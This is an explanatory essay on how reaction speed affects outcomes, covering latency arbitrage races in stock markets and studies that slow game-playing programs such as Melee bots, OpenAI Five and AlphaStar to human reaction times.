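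The model is less accurate about how often market makers cancel in time. With six equal firms, the market maker should succeed in 17 percent of races, but in London a cancellation won only about 10 percent. One reason is that firms outside the top six had posted 58 percent, by value, of the offers that snipers hit. These slower firms tried to cancel in only about 8 percent of the races that involved their offers, compared with 35 percent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower firm has already received notice of the trade by the time it works out that its price is stale.

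The average profit from winning a race was about half a tick, or roughly £2. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. There were about 71,000 races a day across all 350 companies, so the total profit was £132,000 a day.

### From London to the world

The estimate for the whole world rests on the relationship between race profits and trading volume. On each of the 43 days, the researchers compared the profits from races with the value of all trading on the exchange. Volume alone accounted for 81 percent of the day-to-day variation in profits, and the best fit was:

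race profits = 0.000042 × value of shares traded

Races therefore cost 42p for every £10,000 of trading. Applying this rate to all UK share trading, with an adjustment for price volatility, gives an annual cost of between £51 million and £63 million from 2014 to 2018. The world's exchanges reported roughly $114 trillion of share trading in 2018, which at the same rate gives a global cost of $4.8 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the estimate is $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

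The London measurements are much firmer than the global figure, because more than half of the $4.8 billion comes from American exchanges, for which the study had no message data. The true American figure could well be higher, since the United States had 16 stock exchanges trading the same shares, which creates more chances for one price to lag behind another. The total also depends on how a race is defined. If messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other, the 2018 total falls to $2.3 billion, and if they can be 3 ms apart, it rises to $8.4 billion. All these figures exclude currencies, bonds, options and futures, and they count gains before the cost of cables and computers.

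A fifth of trading in London's largest shares took place in races. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim by Bill Harts, who ran a lobbying group for high-frequency traders, that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". The lobby has a stronger case that ordinary savers suffer little harm, since a household buying £10,000 of shares would hardly notice the 42p cost, but the cost is substantial for a pension fund trading billions.

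### Being fast and being fastest

If each opportunity goes to whoever arrives first, a firm's profit should depend on its speed relative to its rivals and hardly at all on its absolute speed. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, using records from the Swedish financial regulator that identify the firm behind every trade. They followed 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014.

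The study measured a firm's reaction time by finding moments when another trader accepted one of the firm's waiting offers and the firm then accepted somebody else's offer in the same stock on the same exchange. The firm can't choose when the first trade happens, so the gap between the two trades shows how quickly it responded. Each firm's reaction time for a given month was a value close to its shortest gap. For the fastest firm, this fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Some slow firms took half a second, no quicker than a person choosing between four buttons.

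Firms with shorter reaction times had higher revenue, but the effect of absolute speed largely disappeared and was no longer statistically significant once Baron and colleagues accounted for each firm's speed rank. Firms outside the five fastest made about 10,900 Swedish kronor a day in these stocks. Being in the top five added about 15,500, and being first added another 24,600. The fastest firm therefore made about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five.

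The fastest firms earned more because they captured more opportunities. Their revenue per krona traded was not reliably higher than other firms'. If they had been better at predicting prices, each trade should have been worth more.

A firm that is good at trading can also afford better equipment, so higher revenue might lead to a higher speed rank, rather than the reverse. Two upgrades help to test this, because the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster connection to firms with computers in its data centre in March 2011 and again in September 2012, and only some firms bought it at once. Baron and colleagues compared three cases in which a firm rose in the speed ranking with four in which a firm fell. Revenue, trading volume and risk-adjusted returns all improved more for the firms that rose. Seven cases are very few, and a firm that buys an upgrade may be improving in other ways at the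 same time, but the result agrees with the pattern across all 16 firms and with the model.

The Swedish figures are for revenue, not profit, but faster firms do not appear to spend everything they gain from speed on equipment. In the public accounts of five large trading firms, technology, communications, administration and other fixed costs made up only 15 to 30 percent of expenses, and profit margins ranged from 27 to 65 percent of trading revenue.

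### Thinking done in advance

In latency arbitrage, people do almost all the thinking before the race to trade begins. They work out which prices move together, how far one must move before a quote on the other is stale, how much to buy, and when not to trade. They test the answers on past data and turn them into a short rule. Some firms build the rule into a chip's circuits because ordinary software is too slow. During the race, the machine only has to compare a new price with a stored threshold and send a mostly prepared message.

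A firm needs a good trading rule to compete, but every serious competitor has a similar one, so the firm that is a few microseconds faster wins. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed.

Even a good rule is sometimes wrong. One second after the London races, about 22 percent of the winners' trades were showing a loss. Some signals were false, and in other cases the price moved in the right direction but not far enough to cover the spread. Each mistake costs about as little as each success gains, so a firm can tolerate that error rate and does not need high accuracy.

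Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost that protection on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order. Knight's staff had installed new trading software on seven of their eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function was meant to break a customer's order into small pieces and send them to the market until the order was complete, but a later change had disconnected the part that counted the shares already traded. A setting in the new software happened to switch the old function on.

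When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which sent out pieces of them without stopping. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It lost over $460 million, roughly $170,000 a second.

The loss was larger because the server reacted quickly and carried out its instructions exactly. A human trader with the same mistaken instruction, placing one order a second, would have made 2,700 trades in that time and would probably have wondered why the order was never complete. Knight's staff reasoned about the problem, but they did so at human speed and misdiagnosed it. They first removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. Employees had received automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

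### Taking the speed advantage away

An exchange can change its rules so that being a few microseconds faster no longer determines who trades. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them at a single price.

This removes most of the advantage in two ways. First, the market maker now has until the end of the interval to cancel a stale quote. If it reacts 100 microseconds later than the snipers, the delay matters only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1 percent of the time. Second, if a stale quote stays in the book, arriving first no longer wins it. Several firms that all know a share is worth £10.10 have to outbid each other, and the price rises towards £10.10 until there is little left to gain.

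From the London data, Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would make it 17 percent cheaper for investors to trade immediately, with a range of 7 to 42 percent depending on how they define a race. This is a model's prediction, based on data from a market that traded continuously. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan matched a real sequence of orders in batches one second apart. The resulting trades and prices were nearly the same as the original ones, so a short wait seems to do little harm to ordinary trading. But this exercise can't show how traders would change their orders under the new rules, and changing that behavior is the main purpose of the reform.

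Batch auctions also face a theoretical objection. In the original model, market makers lose money only to rivals who react to public news. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* adds investors who know something that others don't, and finds that batch auctions are then no longer certain to be cheaper. Market makers can make a profit even under perfect competition. Jagannathan notes that batch auctions haven't caught on despite their apparent advantages, and calls for carefully designed market experiments to find out why. Firms that profit from races have an obvious reason to prefer the present rules, but some objections to batch auctions may still be valid.

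Exchanges have been more willing to try speed bumps, which are short delays added to incoming messages. Delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins a race, because the messages still arrive in the same order. To protect the market maker, the exchange has to delay the messages that accept an offer and let cancellations through at once. In the model with six firms, the chance of being hit then falls from 83 percent to zero, as long as the delay is longer than the market maker's reaction time.

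The American exchange IEX gets part of this effect with 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Its own computers receive prices from other exchanges without that delay, so they can reprice certain waiting offers before a sniper's order arrives. The delay is long enough to matter, because the winner's lead in about nine out of ten London races was no more than about 200 microseconds.

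Trading firms object that such delays make displayed prices less reliable, because a market maker can see the price change elsewhere and cancel its offer while an ordinary investor's order to accept it is held in the delay. The objection has had some success. In 2020, the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe, another exchange operator, for a 4 ms delay on its EDGA exchange that would have applied only to orders accepting an offer, because Cboe hadn't shown that it would treat traders fairly. In the same year, the SEC approved a new type of order on IEX that moves to a safer price when the exchange's computers predict a price change. The trading firm Citadel Securities sued to block it and lost in 2022. The lawsuit suggests that the firm's profits depend on differences as small as 350 microseconds.

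### Slower trading and language models

A trader can also make money by predicting prices better than others over hours, days or years. The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies, which employs mathematicians and scientists to look for weak patterns in large amounts of data. Robert Mercer, its former co-chief executive, said that "we're right 50.75 percent of the time". In the London races, about 70 percent of the trades that made or lost anything made a profit. A fast trader is thus much more likely to profit on each trade, but the profit is small and available only until the old price changes.

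According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of Renaissance, its main fund made more than $100 billion in trading profits between 1988 and 2018, an average of over $3 billion a year. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that all the latency races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. The comparison favors research, because this is the most successful fund of its kind and most professional investors fail to beat the market after fees. The fund's profits also come from many kinds of assets, while the $5 billion covers only shares. Even so, the comparison suggests that the profit available from reaction speed is limited. However fast a firm becomes, it can't earn more from stale quotes than market makers lose on them, while a better prediction can be worth far more than half a tick.

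Language models have entered trading on this slower side. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies published up to September 2026. In 80 of them, a system built on a language model chose trades, which researchers tested on past data, in a simulation or in a live market. These systems read news and price charts, recall earlier decisions and write out their reasoning before deciding what to buy or sell. Other systems search for formulas that predict returns, divide money among investments or watch for excessive risk. The survey lists latency among the main obstacles. A model that reasons for one second before acting takes more than 12,000 times as long as the average winning margin in a London race. In simulated trading benchmarks, language models show the same weakness when prices move quickly.

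The earnings of these systems are harder to determine. Only 47 of the 80 studies explicitly account for trading costs. When a study ignores them, a strategy that trades often can look profitable while losing half a spread on every trade. Only 50 studies describe a way of dividing their data that keeps later information out of earlier decisions, and without this separation a model may be "predicting" prices it has already been given.

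A language model's slowness matters much less if the model does its work before the market opens. One system in the survey, AlphaAgent, proposes a hypothesis about what moves prices, writes it as computer code, checks it against data and revises it. Such code can run without the language model, so a firm could have the model work on a rule all night, then use a much simpler program to apply it in microseconds.

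## Video games with the machine slowed to human reaction times

Researchers can test how much a game-playing program depends on its speed by adding a delay and counting how many games it still wins. No trading firm will give up its speed to run the same test on its profits. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups ran this test on game-playing programs, or something close to it, and the delay reduced performance much more in some games than in others.

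### How to slow a program down

A video game advances in frames, usually 30 or 60 a second. At 60 frames a second, a program can read the state of the game on one frame and press a button on the next, giving it a reaction time of about 17 ms. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) slowed their programs with a queue. Each action a program chooses goes to the back of the queue, and the game carries out the action at the front. If the queue holds d actions, every action takes effect d steps late.

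A step can last several frames, because many programs choose an action only every f frames. An event that happens between two choices also has to wait for the next one, so the average reaction time in frames is:

d × f + (f − 1) / 2

With a queue of 6 and a choice every 2 frames, the delay is 12.5 frames, or 208 ms. Firoiu and colleagues treat 12 frames (200 ms) as the fastest plausible human reaction and 15 frames (250 ms) as an average one.

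The delay slows a program's reactions but does not limit how many actions it can take. A program that acts on every second frame can still carry out 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. The delay is also constant, whereas people may need half a second to choose between several actions. A program with a delay of 230 ms therefore probably still reacts sooner than its human opponent in most game situations.

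### Super Smash Bros. Melee

*Super Smash Bros. Melee* is a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn rewards. The program earned a point for each knockout and a little for damage, and it practised against old copies of itself. It read the characters' positions and speeds from the game's memory rather than from the screen.

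After two weeks of this practice, the researchers took the program to two tournaments, where it played ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th. It came out ahead against all ten, with 65 knockouts to their 36. Its reaction time was 2 frames, or 33 ms.

The program's judgement was much less impressive. It could play only one character on one stage. One professional discovered that if he crouched at the edge of the platform, the program did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers suspected that it had never encountered such a strange tactic while playing against itself.

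A program with fast enough reactions may not need to learn anything. Firoiu and colleagues mention another Melee program that follows a decision tree, a set of handwritten if-then rules. It plays almost perfectly against humans in a limited setting that lets it make full use of its reactions.

The 2017 program may have gained less from its speed than a program playing a different character would. Its character, Captain Falcon, has attacks that take about 15 frames to become dangerous, so even an instant decision to attack leaves the opponent a quarter of a second to respond. Other characters can hit in half that time or on the next frame.

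The researchers then trained versions of the program with a delay. These were still fairly strong with a delay of 2 or 4 frames, but performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10 frames (100 to 167 ms at 60 frames a second), which is still quicker than a person's reaction time.

Firoiu and colleagues suspected that the sharp fall reflected a weakness in the training method as well as the value of fast reactions. A program that learns from rewards has to work out which of its actions earned them. A delay puts more time between an action and its reward, so it makes learning harder as well as playing. People, by contrast, have had all their lives to learn to deal with a delay of about 200 ms.

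The 2018 experiments showed the same pattern in more games. Longer delays, up to 333 ms, clearly lowered scores on five of six Atari games, while results on the sixth, *Ms. Pac-Man*, were mixed. In Melee, programs trained against the game's own computer opponent learned more slowly and ended with lower scores as the delay rose from zero to 250 ms.

### Predicting the state in which an action will land

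A player with delayed reactions has to predict what the situation will be when its action takes effect. In Melee, each character is always in one of more than 300 animation states, such as running, crouching or lying stunned after a hit, and the right action depends on which one. Small differences in distance also determine whether an attack hits. The best response to what a program sees now may therefore be useless 200 ms later.

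The program can read its queue of waiting actions, so in principle it could learn the best choice for every combination of game state and queue. But the Melee programs chose among 54 actions, which means a queue of six could hold 54⁶, or about 25 billion, different sequences.

People seem to solve the problem by anticipating. Firoiu and colleagues point to a visual illusion in which a moving object appears further along its path than it really is, which suggests that the brain shows us a forecast. They gave their program a similar ability in the form of a predictive model, P. It takes a game state and an action, and estimates the state one step later. The program uses it as follows:

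1. It reads the current state of the game.
2. It takes the oldest action in the queue, which the game is about to carry out, and uses P to estimate the state that will follow.
3. It applies P to that estimate and the next action in the queue, and continues until it has gone through the whole queue.
4. It chooses a new action for the final estimate, which describes the moment when that action will take effect.

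With a queue of d actions, a₀ to a_(d−1), and a current state s₀, the calculation is:

s_(i+1) = P(s_i, a_i), for i = 0 to d − 1

This is the same remedy as the predictor for balancing a stick, except that nobody has an equation for Melee. The program has to learn P by comparing its estimates with what actually happened. P combines the outputs of three small neural networks:

P(s, a) = F × (s + D) + (1 − F) × N

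D is an estimated change to the old state, and N is an entirely new state. F lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight each receives. A character's position usually changes only slightly from one step to the next, so the old value plus a small change is a good estimate. When a hit stuns a running character, P can use the new value instead.

Firoiu and colleagues compared three programs, each with a queue of 4 actions and a choice every 3 frames, for a reaction time of about 217 ms. One made no predictions, one predicted two steps ahead and one predicted all four. Prediction made the programs slightly worse against the game's built-in opponent, because that opponent is easy to exploit and the predictive model slowed training. When the three programs trained against each other, the one that predicted all four steps beat the others by a wide margin.

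The researchers also arranged games against a professional known as Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and 41st in the world:

| Average reaction time | Steps predicted | Training | Program's wins | Program's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | none | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | all 6 | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 242 ms | all 7 | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

The programs with a predictive model won 5 games out of 15, which would put them about 120 Elo points below Professor Pro. The program without one lost every game, even though it had more training than the first predictive version. With so few games, this is only weak evidence that prediction helps. If prediction made no difference, the predictive programs would still have won all five of those games about 15 percent of the time. The contest between the three programs is better evidence.

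Prediction didn't completely remove the handicap. The model treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it can learn what players usually do next but can't predict a decision that this player hasn't made yet. Prediction also takes computing time, and with a queue of 9, the program had to make so many predictions for each action that it couldn't keep up with the game.

### Blade & Soul

The Korean company NCSOFT tested programs with delayed reactions against stronger opposition in its game *Blade & Soul*, which includes duels of up to three minutes between two fighters. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes adding an average delay of 230 ms, which it gives as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides played the same type of fighter with the same set of skills.

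The researchers trained three programs to fight in different styles by rewarding each one differently. The aggressive program lost points for every moment the fight went on and for keeping its distance. The defensive program had no such penalties, and its reward gave more weight to its own health than to its opponent's. The balanced program's rewards were in between. Five professionals played against the programs, including the world champions of 2015 to 2017, some in private tests and some on stage at the 2018 world championship. The aggressive program won 11 games and lost 1, the balanced one won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive one won 5 and lost 5.

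With reaction times roughly equal, two of the programs were about as good as the best humans, and the third, the aggressive one, was far better. All three had the same delay, so reaction speed can't explain the difference between them. Nor was the aggressive program a better fighter in general. When Oh and colleagues had each program play 1,000 games against another program they had trained without any particular style, the aggressive one won 59.5 percent, slightly less than the balanced one (63.8 percent) and the defensive one (63.2 percent).

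Constant attack was especially effective against people. In interviews after the private tests, the researchers learned that human players often need short breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive program never gave them. A program doesn't tire or lose concentration, and delaying its reactions doesn't change that. The human players may also have needed the breaks to think, in which case the program also benefited from thinking faster.

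Twelve games are a small sample, and the professionals in the private tests could play each program as often as they liked. Oh and colleagues didn't report any games without the delay, so their results show how well the programs played with a 230 ms delay but not how much the delay weakened their play.

### Quake III Arena

In *Quake III Arena*, players move through a three-dimensional world seen from their character's point of view. The research company DeepMind trained programs to play a version of capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a tournament with 40 experienced players of such games. On maps new to both sides, a team of two programs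 captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans.

The programs had no imposed delay. They received the game as a coarse image of 84 by 84 pixels, 15 times a second, so they were slower than the Melee program but still quicker than people. After an opponent came into view, the programs took an average of 258 ms to attempt a tag, and the humans took 559 ms. These times include turning to aim, so they are longer than pure reaction times. The programs succeeded in 80 percent of their attempts and the humans in 48 percent. People did better at long range, where their sharper picture helped. Humans made 17 percent of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5 percent for the programs.

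To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers made some of the programs' successful tags fail at random in games against *Quake III*'s built-in scripted opponents, set to the third of five levels. When the programs' accuracy fell from 80 to 40 percent, below the human 48 percent, their win rate fell from 100 to 90 percent. At close to human accuracy, they still won more often than the human players did.

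The researchers tested response time in much the same way, discarding a share of the attempted tags so that a successful one took longer on average. The win rate didn't change until the average time to a successful tag passed 375 ms, and at 448 ms it had dropped to 85 percent. Humans averaged 627 ms.

These results suggest that speed and accuracy were only part of the programs' advantage, but the tests were too easy to show how large a part. A program that wins every game can become much worse before it starts to lose any, so we can't calculate how many Elo points it lost in falling to 85 percent. Discarding tags is also an imperfect substitute for an imposed delay, because the program still detects opponents, turns and moves as quickly as before, and only its tags are delayed.

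People could also beat the faster programs by learning the programs' behavior. DeepMind asked two professional game testers to play as a team on a single complicated map. After six hours of practice, they won consistently. They had charted the routes the programs preferred and talked to each other throughout the game to avoid them. On maps that changed every game, this knowledge was useless, and they won only 25 percent of the time.

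### Trained with a delay or slowed afterwards

The researchers trained the *Quake III* programs at full speed and impaired them only afterwards. An impaired program keeps using a strategy suited to its old abilities. For example, it may wait for an opponent to appear around a corner because it has always been able to tag first. A program trained with the handicap would have learned to avoid such situations. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore describe the impaired programs' win rates as a lower bound on what the programs could achieve.

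In a simpler game, the length of the delay changed how programs learned to play. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, trained programs on *Footsies*, a fighting game with only a few moves. Each move beats some of the others and loses to the rest, as in rock-paper-scissors. With no delay, the programs learned to play purely by reacting, much like the robot hand in Tokyo, because they could always see an attack begin in time to respond. As the delay grew, they could no longer react to some moves and had to predict them. With very long delays, they played almost at random.

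A program that has only played with instant reactions may never learn to anticipate its opponent. If someone then adds a 200 ms delay, the program loses its only way to win. It would play much worse, which would make fast reactions seem more important than they are for a player that has had a chance to adapt to the delay.

Training with the delay avoids this problem, but the delay makes learning harder, as Firoiu and colleagues found in 2017. If the program does badly, the training method may be at fault, but if it does well, the result is easy to interpret because the program reached that level with a human reaction time.

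In a later, fairer test, DeepMind trained new *Quake III* programs that saw everything 267 ms late, according to *Capture the Flag*, its blog post about the published study. Strong human players won only 21 percent of games against them. If there were no draws, that win rate puts the delayed programs about 230 Elo points ahead. This is the best evidence from *Quake III* that the programs didn't depend on faster reactions to beat people.

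The programs' speed may still have helped them. In the original tournament, no all-human team beat a team of two undelayed programs, so the humans' 21 percent against delayed programs may be an improvement. The comparison is loose, because the post gives few details about the second test and the players may have been different. The delay also didn't make the programs' aim less accurate.

### Dota 2

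In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling a hero who has special abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's *Dota 2* program, OpenAI Five, is the best-known case of a machine beating top professionals while reacting about as fast as they do.

An early version of OpenAI's Dota 2 bot was much quicker, with an average reaction time of 82.5 ms. Greg Brockman of OpenAI explained the calculation in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the bot received information every fourth frame. Information about an event therefore reached the bot after a delay of 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames, or 1.5 on average, and the bot could respond one frame later. The total is 2.5 frames of 33 ms each.

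Before a public match in August 2018, OpenAI raised its program's reaction time from 80 to 200 ms. It reported no evidence that this had changed how the program played, and attributed the program's strength to teamwork and coordination rather than reflexes, but gave no figures to support this impression. OpenAI (2018) reported that, with the longer reaction time, the program won two out of three games against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. The humans won the third game, after the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the program.

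Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain where the reaction time of the final version came from. The program still received information every fourth frame. But the game no longer paused while the program was choosing an action. It ran on for four more frames, and the action took effect at the end of them. A surprising event could happen at any point within a group of four frames, so the program's response came 5, 6, 7 or 8 frames after it:

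(5 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 4 = 6.5 frames, or 217 ms

The program's reaction time ranges from 167 to 267 ms. OpenAI chose this delay partly to bring the program closer to human reaction times and partly to save computing power, since neither the game nor the program had to wait for the other. The program trained with the delay, so the problem of slowing a program after training doesn't arise.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Irpan (2019) thought the program's reaction times looked more believable than before. He noted that a ranking site placed OG only 11th at the time, but he expected that with enough training the program could beat the higher-ranked teams too. Over four days that month, the program played 7,257 games against members of the public and won 99.4 percent of them, including 3,140 that the human team abandoned.

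In August 2018, with a reaction time of 200 ms, the program lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then lost both of its games at that year's world championship event. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. Its reaction time was about the same in April 2019 as in August 2018, so faster reactions can't explain the improvement.

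After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second program from scratch with the final design. It won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five, equivalent to a lead of about 680 Elo points. Both programs ran in the same environment with the same built-in delay, so the entire difference must have come from better decisions.

OpenAI Five still had some advantages over people. Berner and colleagues compare its reaction time of 217 ms with a typical human's 250 ms, but say that people probably react more slowly in a real game. The program also received all the available information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find it. The match rules also suited the program, which could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and did not have to handle items that let a player control several units at once.

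A delay of 200 ms seems to matter much less in *Dota 2* than in *Melee*. In a fighting game like *Melee*, an attack can begin and land within a quarter of a second, so a slow player often has no chance to respond. Quick reactions also help in *Dota 2* fights, but much of the game depends on decisions that take minutes to have their full effect, such as where to send each hero and when to start a battle. When OpenAI trained its program to give more weight to rewards 6 to 12 minutes away, the program won more games.

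### Recent Melee programs

Melee programs have kept improving since 2018, and many now play with a longer delay than the early researchers used. Slippi-AI is the successor to the Melee programs described above. According to vladfi1 in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, it starts by imitating recordings of human games, so it plays much more like a person than its predecessor did. Imitation should also make a delay easier to cope with, because the people in the recordings had slow reactions and the program learns habits that allow for them.

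In *Faynt*, by contrast, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) added no delay because they wanted the strongest possible Melee program. Their program, Faynt, learned from about 840,000 human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its smaller version takes an average of 5.2 ms to choose an action, well within a single frame. It played 14 other released programs, which have delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 ms), and won 240 of 244 games.

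Reacting several hundred milliseconds faster than the opponent is a huge advantage in a fighting game, and Janati and colleagues say they haven't isolated its effect. But Faynt also won all 68 games it played against a version of Slippi-AI with no delay, so it must have won those mainly by playing better. It could well have beaten some of the 14 delayed programs without its speed advantage too. To find out, researchers would have to train Faynt with a delay of 21 frames and play the 244 games again.

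## StarCraft II: action rate and precision

A program that is delayed so that it reacts no faster than a person can still act more often and more precisely. Both advantages help in *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which two players build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals. AlphaStar's average reaction time was no better than a person's, so people mostly argued about how many actions it took and how precise they were.

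### Why the game rewards many exact actions

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and fighting units, a side of the game known as macro. Both players act at the same time, so a player who gives the same orders in less time has a larger army sooner. A chess game lasts about 40 moves per player, while *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (Thompson, Blair et al., 2013) reports an average of 1,635 for the *StarCraft II* games it analysed.

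Micro is the control of individual units in a fight. A player can save a wounded unit by selecting it and pulling it back before its health runs out, then use it again a few seconds later. A single order to the whole group would leave the wounded unit fighting until it died. Each rescue takes at least two exact actions and fails if the player clicks the wrong unit. Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that good micro often lets an outnumbered player win.

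For years, simple programs have controlled dozens of units at once, some of them taking tens of thousands of actions a minute. Yet *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that no program before AlphaStar had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur. A high action rate is not enough to beat strong players without a sound plan for the economy and the army.

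### What separates good players from ordinary ones

*StarCraft II* sorts players into leagues by strength. Thompson and colleagues collected one recorded game from each of 3,360 people, including 55 professionals and players from the Bronze (lowest), Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond and Masters leagues. A player sees only a small part of the map in detail at a time, so the researchers measured how long each person took to act after moving the view to a new place. This response delay averaged 720 ms. It is much longer than a simple reaction time because the player has to take in the scene and decide what to do.

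The researchers then used 15 measures of play to predict which of two leagues a player belonged to. For Platinum and Masters, the prediction was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the larger league. Response delay was one of the two most useful measures in four of the five comparisons. In the fifth, between Diamond players and professionals, action rate came first and response delay fourth. This result is less certain because there were few professionals and the prediction was only slightly better than always guessing Diamond (97 against 94 percent).

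Bronze players typically spent five seconds at each place on the map and took about four actions there. Professionals took a similar number in half the time. But Thompson and colleagues observed players without changing anyone's speed. A player who already knows what to do will act sooner after moving the view, so a short delay can come from knowledge as well as quick reactions.

*Over the Hill at 24* (Thompson, Blair and Henrey, 2014) used the same data and found that response delay starts to grow at about age 24, with a plausible range of 20 to 29. It found no sign that the delay grows more slowly in higher leagues. A typical 39-year-old Bronze player takes about 150 ms longer to respond than a 24-year-old in the same league, which adds up to 30 seconds over the 200 changes of view in a 15-minute game. Responses slow by about 10 ms a year, compared with half a millisecond a year in the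 simple clicking test of Woods and colleagues, so slower hands probably explain little of the slowing.

An older player who holds the same rank despite slower responses must be compensating in other ways. Older players set up a wider variety of keyboard shortcuts and ordered more attacks through the small overview map, which doesn't require moving the main view. They also built fewer of the units that need careful aiming. Thompson and colleagues treat these only as possible ways of compensating, because they searched many measures for differences. Some differences went the other way. For example, older players used their shortcuts less often overall.

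### Ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against many versions of itself. In December 2018 it won five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The game has three races, each with its own units, and AlphaStar had learned only one, the Protoss. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played a different race. When DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played a new version live and won, which made AlphaStar's record 10–1.

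DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions. The agent averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Its delay between observation and action averaged 350 ms. About 250 ms of this was the wait between observations. Choosing an action took 50 ms, and sending messages to and from the game took another 50 ms.

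The average for TLO was misleading because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly. Five days later, DeepMind added a note explaining this and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Critics pointed mainly to AlphaStar's short bursts of rapid actions. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 600 actions a minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a full minute. The first cap allows 50 actions in 5 seconds, and AlphaStar could have taken all 50 within one second, a momentary rate of 3,000 a minute. Viewers saw the game's counter pass 1,000 during fights, but it counts some actions more than once, so that figure isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's caps.

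In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar attacked with Stalkers, which can teleport a short distance. MaNa had Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups, attacked from three sides and kept moving the wounded ones out of range. Commentators thought no human could have done this. MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar had won whenever the armies were about equal in size, and attributed its victories to execution because the games had contained few crucial decisions.

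AlphaStar had picked up some of the human habit of repeating unnecessary orders, although critics also complained that, unlike professionals, who waste many clicks, it wasted none in these fights. One critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose analysis Boing Boing quoted, suspected that DeepMind had to loosen the cap because the program couldn't unlearn this habit, and that the program then came to depend on superhuman bursts. DeepMind said it had taken the caps from human statistics. Pietikäinen was guessing about the cause, but DeepMind confirmed in a note that the bursts happened.

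Critics also objected to how much AlphaStar could see. In the first ten games, it received the details of every visible unit anywhere on the map, although enemy units out of its own units' sight stayed hidden. A person has to keep moving the view, which takes time and actions. DeepMind's researchers said that a game contains two to three times as many actions when these moves are included. AlphaStar could use its actions to give orders instead, and could fight in three places while seeing all of them at once.

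The version that lost to MaNa had to move its view around the map, but it had also trained for only seven days, so its loss doesn't prove that the whole-map view had decided the earlier games. Versions with about that much training had lost 94 percent of their games against the versions that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's internal ratings, a program with a movable view was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map.

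### Why no single number makes the comparison fair

Korzekwa examined the recorded games to find out what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270. Its fastest five seconds, at a rate of 495, came during the fight that probably won it the game. MaNa reached a higher five-second peak of 615, but he did so early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order.

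To show how little such switching matters, Korzekwa played two games against the computer, one normally and one with as many pointless actions as possible. His action rate rose from 50 to 130 a minute, and he played about equally well in both games.

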